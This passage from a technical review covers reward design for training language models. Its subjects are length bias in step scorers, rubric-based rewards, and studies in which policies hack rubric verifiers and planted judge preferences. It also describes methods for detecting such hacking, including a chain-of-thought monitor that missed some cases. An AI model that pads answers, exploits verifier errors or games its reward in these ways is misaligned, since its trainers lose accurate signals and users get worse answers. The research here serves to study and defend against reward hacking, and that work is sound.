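At λ = 1, the correct beginning of a failed solution earns as much per word as a successful solution. The policy can then gain by adding safe, correct text before it reaches the hard part. At λ = 0, training still slightly discourages the correct beginning, but much less than the text after the mistake.

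Han and colleagues tested both settings on a 4-billion-parameter model. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increased its average answer length from 1,506 to 1,959 and lowered its accuracy on four mathematics tests from 65.7% to 64.0%. They chose λ = 0. They also treat any answer that exceeds the length limit as wrong from the first word, so a model cannot earn credit by never finishing.

The improvement over ordinary training seems to come from locating the mistake. When the same strong model judged only whether each solution was right, accuracy was 62.4%, hardly better than the 61.7% from automatic answer checks. Cliff depends on the judge's ability to find the mistake. On 50 failed solutions, with a correct solution for reference, the best judge chose a sentence that was on average 1.2 sentences away from the one human experts had marked, compared with 3.3 for an open 32-billion-parameter model.

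### When the scorer prefers longer steps

Even a well-chosen combination rule depends on the scores that go into it. A scorer has a length bias if a step's score changes with its length while its content and correctness stay the same. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by lengthening existing solution steps, either by repeating text or by having DeepSeek-V3 reword them at greater length with the same meaning. A PRM scored both versions and consistently gave the longer ones higher scores.

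Taking the minimum step score stops a policy from gaining by adding steps, but the policy can still exploit this bias by wording its weakest step more elaborately to raise that score.

CoLD corrects the score with a second model, which estimates how much a wordy style is inflating it. If r is the PRM's score and b is that estimate, between 0 and 1, then

corrected score = r × b − c × b − α × length,

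where c and α are constants that the developer chooses. The first two terms equal (r − c) × b, so a higher estimate of b lowers the score only when c is larger than r. Suppose c is 1 and α is 0.001. A concise step of 20 tokens with r = 0.90 and b = 0.5 gets −0.07, while a wordy version of 80 tokens with r = 0.93 and b = 0.9 gets −0.14. The PRM alone would have preferred the wordy step.

In the full version, Zheng and colleagues train both models together. They penalise the PRM if its scores correlate with length, and reward the second model if its estimates do. They also add random noise to the second model's input so that it learns style and length rather than meaning. The two models must still predict correctness labels together, which keeps the PRM from ignoring the mathematics.

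For the main test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each problem in two mathematics collections, and each version of the PRM chose one:

| PRM | Accuracy | Average length of chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 57.9% | 440 |
| With a length penalty only | 58.2% | 398 |
| With the penalty and a separately trained bias estimate | 60.1% | 315 |
| With the penalty, and both models trained together | 61.5% | 258 |

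The full correction chose solutions that were 41% shorter and more often right. The plain length penalty did little for accuracy, presumably because it penalizes necessary words as well as unnecessary ones. With solutions from two weaker models, the full correction raised accuracy by only 1.1 points for each model. Zheng and colleagues also used the corrected PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a 1.5-billion-parameter policy became more accurate and wrote shorter answers than with the uncorrected PRM.

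Other scorers are biased against long steps. GPT-5-mini, the step judge that Murugaboopathy and colleagues tested, was much too strict on them, although the researchers compared different steps rather than two wordings of the same step. A length penalty would make that judge worse. The direction of length bias depends on the scorer, so a developer should try the rewording test on a scorer before correcting its length bias.

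### Telling useful reasoning from padding

Developers can't simply reward short answers, because some extra reasoning helps. Han and colleagues' policy wrote longer answers with Cliff than with ordinary training, averaging 1,506 against 1,279, and its accuracy was four points higher. In the video study, the agent with the best scores also wrote the most reasoning per turn. Zheng and colleagues found that a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels chose shorter solutions than two other uncorrected PRMs but was no more accurate than either.

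Counting phrases that suggest careful thought doesn't show whether a model is checking its work or padding. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, expressions such as "let's check" became more frequent as accuracy rose under conditional rewards. In the video study, training with the fixed process weight also produced more self-correction phrases than outcome-only training, but a much lower average score. A policy can write "let's check" without checking anything, and Zhao and colleagues did not assess whether the corrections were valid.

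A more direct test is to remove a step and run rollouts from the remaining steps. If the model succeeds just as often without the step, the step was probably padding. To test checking steps this way, a developer would have to remove them from many solutions, including some with errors, and see whether accuracy falls, because a good check changes the answer only when there is a mistake to catch. In the class-average problem, adding up the scores a second time doesn't change a solution that already has the correct total of 2,520, but it could correct one that has 2,500.

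## Rubric rewards and answers written to cover the list

A policy can raise a rubric score by mentioning more items, just as it can raise a sum of step scores by writing more steps. Developers use rubrics mainly where no program can check the answer, as in medical advice, so they often have no outcome label to expose the padding.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Language models wrote the rubrics, working from a reference answer to each question. During training, an LLM judge, called a verifier in this role, checks an answer against each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

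reward = Σ w_j c_j ÷ Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the verifier judges that the answer meets it and 0 if not. GRPO then compares the rewards of 16 answers to the same question.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria:

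| Criterion | Category | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Sets out the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Doesn't omit the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

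An answer that met every criterion except the second, the dose, would still get 4.3 of the 5.3 available points, or 0.81, even though the dose is what the question asked for.

Most rubrics grade the finished answer. The fourth criterion here grades the reasoning shown in that answer, and some rubrics grade the trajectory itself. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes one for mathematics that penalises spurious reasoning steps that a check of the final answer would miss. Both kinds of rubric have the same weakness, because the policy earns credit item by item and loses none for text that no item covers.

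### A padded answer that scores higher

Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for things to include and one against false or irrelevant content, all with equal weight.

| Answer | Inclusions | No false or irrelevant content | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 5 of 9 | Pass | 0.6 |
| Padded | 8 of 9 | Fail | 0.8 |

If half the answers in a group are concise and half are padded, GRPO turns this gap into advantages of −1 for the concise answers and +1 for the padded ones, so training pushes the policy strongly towards padding. The padded answer also fails the last criterion only once, whether it contains one false sentence or ten, so errors after the first don't lower its reward any further.

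The concise answer would win only if the last criterion weighed more than three of the others combined, or over a quarter of the total weight. Making that criterion a penalty hardly helps. If a fault subtracts a point and the developer divides by the nine positive points, the concise answer scores 0.56 and the other scores 0.78.

Most doctors would prefer the padded answer if its three extra items are warnings that a patient needs and its false sentence is trivial. The reward goes wrong when the rubric's weights differ from what readers care about.

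### Verifiers that give credit too easily

A policy can get reward it doesn't deserve because the verifier misapplies the rubric, or because the rubric doesn't cover something that makes answers bad. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately.

To study verifier error, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model four times, on medical and scientific questions and with a weak and a strong verifier. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference judges and took no part in training. Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit, and calculated

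exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.

| Verifier | Agreement with reference judges | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% in both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

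By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the policy's answers didn't meet about two-thirds of the criteria they were newly getting credit for. The true share is probably higher, since a criterion counts as unmet only if all three judges reject it. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points.

Results on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, were similar. The untrained model scored 21.4%. With the weak verifier, the policy peaked at 29.3% after 200 updates and fell to 27.7% by update 450, while the scores that verifier gave it kept rising. With the strong verifier, the policy finished at 31.6%.

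Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain 53,447 of these undeserved credits, and sorted the explanations into three types of error. The bicarbonate rubric can illustrate each of them:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted only some of them. An answer might use the patient's weight but ignore the blood values.
- In 34.6%, the verifier treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. An answer might recommend a partial dose without explaining why, and still get credit for the explanation.
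- In 29.4%, the verifier matched too loosely. An answer might discuss safe dosing in general and get credit for recommending 150 units.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A better verifier therefore leaves a policy fewer errors of the same kinds to exploit.

### Rubrics that mostly reward mentioning things

To study the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. When the three reference judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When they judged the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

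| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The same class of judge made both comparisons, so a careless verifier can't explain the reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the rubrics caused it. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which reward it for leaving out something such as a false claim, carried 8.6%, far below the quarter that the concise answer needed in the example above. People find it much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than to list all the ways an answer can mislead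 or ramble.

During training, answers met more of the criteria for including something (presence criteria), up from 27.6% to 42.5%, but slightly fewer of the criteria for leaving something out (absence criteria), down from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a sentence about consulting a doctor to almost any answer, but it has to know a specific medical fact to state it, and the share of criteria met for such facts rose by only 12.5 points.

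Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers to the same question tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but not more absence criteria (−0.01). Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher, so the extra errors seem to come from writing more.

The judges had instructions to tie the factual score to the number of false claims, and to prefer a short, accurate answer over a long list with several mistakes. They will therefore mark down a long answer even if it is as reliable, sentence for sentence, as a short one. Many readers would agree with them, but the 78.4% in the rubric-free verdict partly reflects these instructions.

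The study has other limits. All the judges are models. They agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but that check covered single criteria, not overall preferences, and used answers from older GPT-4 models. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs. The link between presence criteria and length is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether training a policy on rebalanced rubrics would keep its answers short.

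A model that writes criticism learned a similar habit from a reward for coverage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a model to compare two answers and explain its choice, and rewarded it for making the same points as a human critic. They first measured the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results fell even as its reward rose.

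Suppose the human made three points. A model that makes three points and matches two of the human's has a recall of 0.67, while one that makes twelve and matches all three has a recall of 1. A rubric with only presence criteria also measures recall. Precision, the share of the model's own points that match, is 0.67 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, is 0.67 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so it favours the shorter list.

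Wang and colleagues switched to F1, but late in training the model began to repeat identical criticisms, and they had to tell the judge to check for repetition first. As with step scores, a measure's accuracy on finished work did not predict how well it would work in training. Recall had been the most accurate measure when the strongest judge they tried applied it to 49 existing critiques.

### How policies find a judge's preferences

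Policies also exploit preferences that have nothing to do with the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such preferences deliberately in an environment called CHERRL. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature:

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

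The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on health questions and instruction-following tasks. They recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus. They dated the start of hacking to the update at which the gap between training reward and rubric score had widened and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 updates, before any hacking. It is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

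| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm or blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Warm or blessing phrases | n/a | None seen |
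| Health | A fixed three-part format | n/a | None seen |

The policy found a preference sooner when good answers already tended to have the preferred feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training then makes the feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from six cases on one small model, but the policy found the preferences in the same order when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

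The hacking afterwards spread faster for features the model could produce more easily. In five of the six cases, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 updates. The exception was the three-part format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The harm varied too. The model scored 42.8% on HealthBench before training, 47.4% after training without a planted preference, and 36.1% after training with a planted preference for self-praise.

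CHERRL did not plant a preference for verbosity, so it doesn't directly measure padding. Its results suggest that models would easily find and exploit a preference for long answers, because longer answers tend to meet more criteria and any model can write more. In the instruction-following run with planted words, three of eight automated detectors flagged growing length as part of the shortcut, although the bonus didn't depend on length.

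### Changing the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from the obvious remedy, adding criteria against bad content. Their policy scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench questions whether or not their rubrics included these pitfall criteria. They suggest that a language model writing pitfalls in advance can't easily predict a policy's mistakes. HealthBench is also a poor test of this remedy because presence criteria carry 76.1% of its weight, according to Mahmoud and colleagues, so a policy would gain little by becoming less wordy. It is still unknown whether penalties aimed at a policy's actual faults would work.

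In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) look for those faults as they appear. In their example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that says so gets full marks even if it adds an unnecessary remark about how the milky substance dissolves in acid. Nobody would have thought to write a criterion against that remark in advance.

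During training, the method takes answers from the current policy and from an earlier or untrained version. A language model compares eight pairs of answers for each question and turns the differences into about eight new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on tests that included open-ended chat and graduate-level science questions.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in each training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding the right criteria lowers the limit on the error. The proof doesn't help if the model that writes the new criteria is biased toward needless detail, because those criteria may just give the policy more items to cover.

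Another approach concentrates on the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why mistakes in ranking these answers do the most damage. In the standard theory, training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r ÷ β), where r is the answer's reward and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β = 0.1, the factor for an answer with a reward of 1 is 148 times the factor for one with a reward of 0.5. Errors in scoring poor answers therefore do little harm, but a rubric that gives a padded answer the same marks as an excellent one will misdirect training.

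Their method gives GPT-4.1 the two answers that score highest under the current rubric and has it write criteria that separate them. The table shows how often the resulting policies beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger model built on the same base:

| Training | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a strong model's answers | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Original rubric | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Rubric refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% |
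| Rubric refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Rubric refined on four varied pairs of great answers | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Refining the rubric with good answers hardly helped, but refining it with varied, excellent answers helped a lot. In health, training on the original rubric did worse than plain imitation. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the contests. This was a deliberate choice to isolate how well a rubric captures one judge's preferences, but if GPT-4.1 favors long answers, a refined rubric will capture that too. The policies' HealthBench scores also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35, which is somewhat more independent evidence.

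*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective criteria before training begins and presents this as a complement to methods that act during training.

### Dropout, length penalties and early stopping

Developers can also keep the rubric and change how they use it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random share of the criteria at each update, so that no single criterion earns reward every time. They scored answers to new questions with a stronger judge than the one used in training. The figures are averages over updates 400 to 600 for a policy with 8 billion parameters:

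| Training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The gains were largest on criteria that require substance, such as comparisons and limitations. Without dropout, late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues also tried a published method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most. It scored 27.0% in medicine, worse than the unchanged rubric.

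Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout can't supply a missing criterion, and on average it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. In the ten-criterion example, the padded answer might meet the same five inclusions as the concise one and three more. If the program then keeps five criteria at random, the padded answer wins 68% of the time, ties 26% and loses 6%.

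A length penalty would discourage padding more directly. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much answers grew but did not train with a penalty, so the case for using one in rubric training rests on arithmetic and on results from other settings. If the concise answer has 150 words and the padded one 400, a penalty of 0.08 per 100 words cancels the padded answer's lead of 0.2. But each criterion is worth only 0.1, so the same penalty discourages the model from meeting any criterion that takes more than 125 words, however important. In the CoLD experiments, correcting step scores for length bias worked much better than a plain length penalty, and rubric scores might need a similar correction.

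Early stopping accepts that the policy will eventually exploit the reward, and tries to end training before it does. The verifier's score is useless for this purpose, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers to each question, and then measure how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

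gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)] per token

If the average log probability is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best score those judges awarded, while stopping at the verifier's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

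This guards against a weak verifier but not against a bad rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving to the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the final medical policy.

Reading the training logs can catch some of what the gap misses. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers from a CHERRL run and looks for a growing shortcut, without seeing the planted bonus. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates fell a total of 11 updates outside the ranges the researchers considered plausible. A monitor that read sampled chains of thought one update at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

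### Rubrics compared with a single overall score

The main alternative for open-ended work is to have a judge give each answer one overall score, and rubrics still have the better record. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench questions:

| Reward | Reference answer used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score from 1 to 10 | No | 23.9% |
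| Machine-written rubric | No | 32.0% |
| Overall score from 1 to 10 | Yes | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric | Yes | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | n/a | 34.8% |

Grading with rubrics worked better than grading without them, whether or not the grader had a reference answer. Machine-written rubrics did as well as those written by physicians, which matters because experts are expensive to hire. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

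HealthBench is graded with rubrics, so policies trained on rubrics may have a hidden advantage there. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a fairer check because it is multiple-choice, so covering more items earns nothing. The best rubric method beat the overall-score method by up to a relative 7% on GPQA, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Some of the benefit is therefore real, but it is much smaller on a test that isn't graded with rubrics.

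When Gunjal and colleagues had judge models of different sizes choose between a physician-approved answer and a deliberately damaged one, every judge did better with a rubric, and the smallest improved the most. Overall scores can also encourage padding, since reward models trained on people's preferences tend to score longer answers higher. With a rubric, a developer can at least see which criteria the policy has started to satisfy superficially, and change them.

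In the best method in these tests, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, rather than adding up scores for each criterion. This lets the judge mark down a bloated answer that meets every criterion, which the weighted formula cannot do unless a criterion covers the fault. However, the developer can no longer trace the reward to particular criteria.
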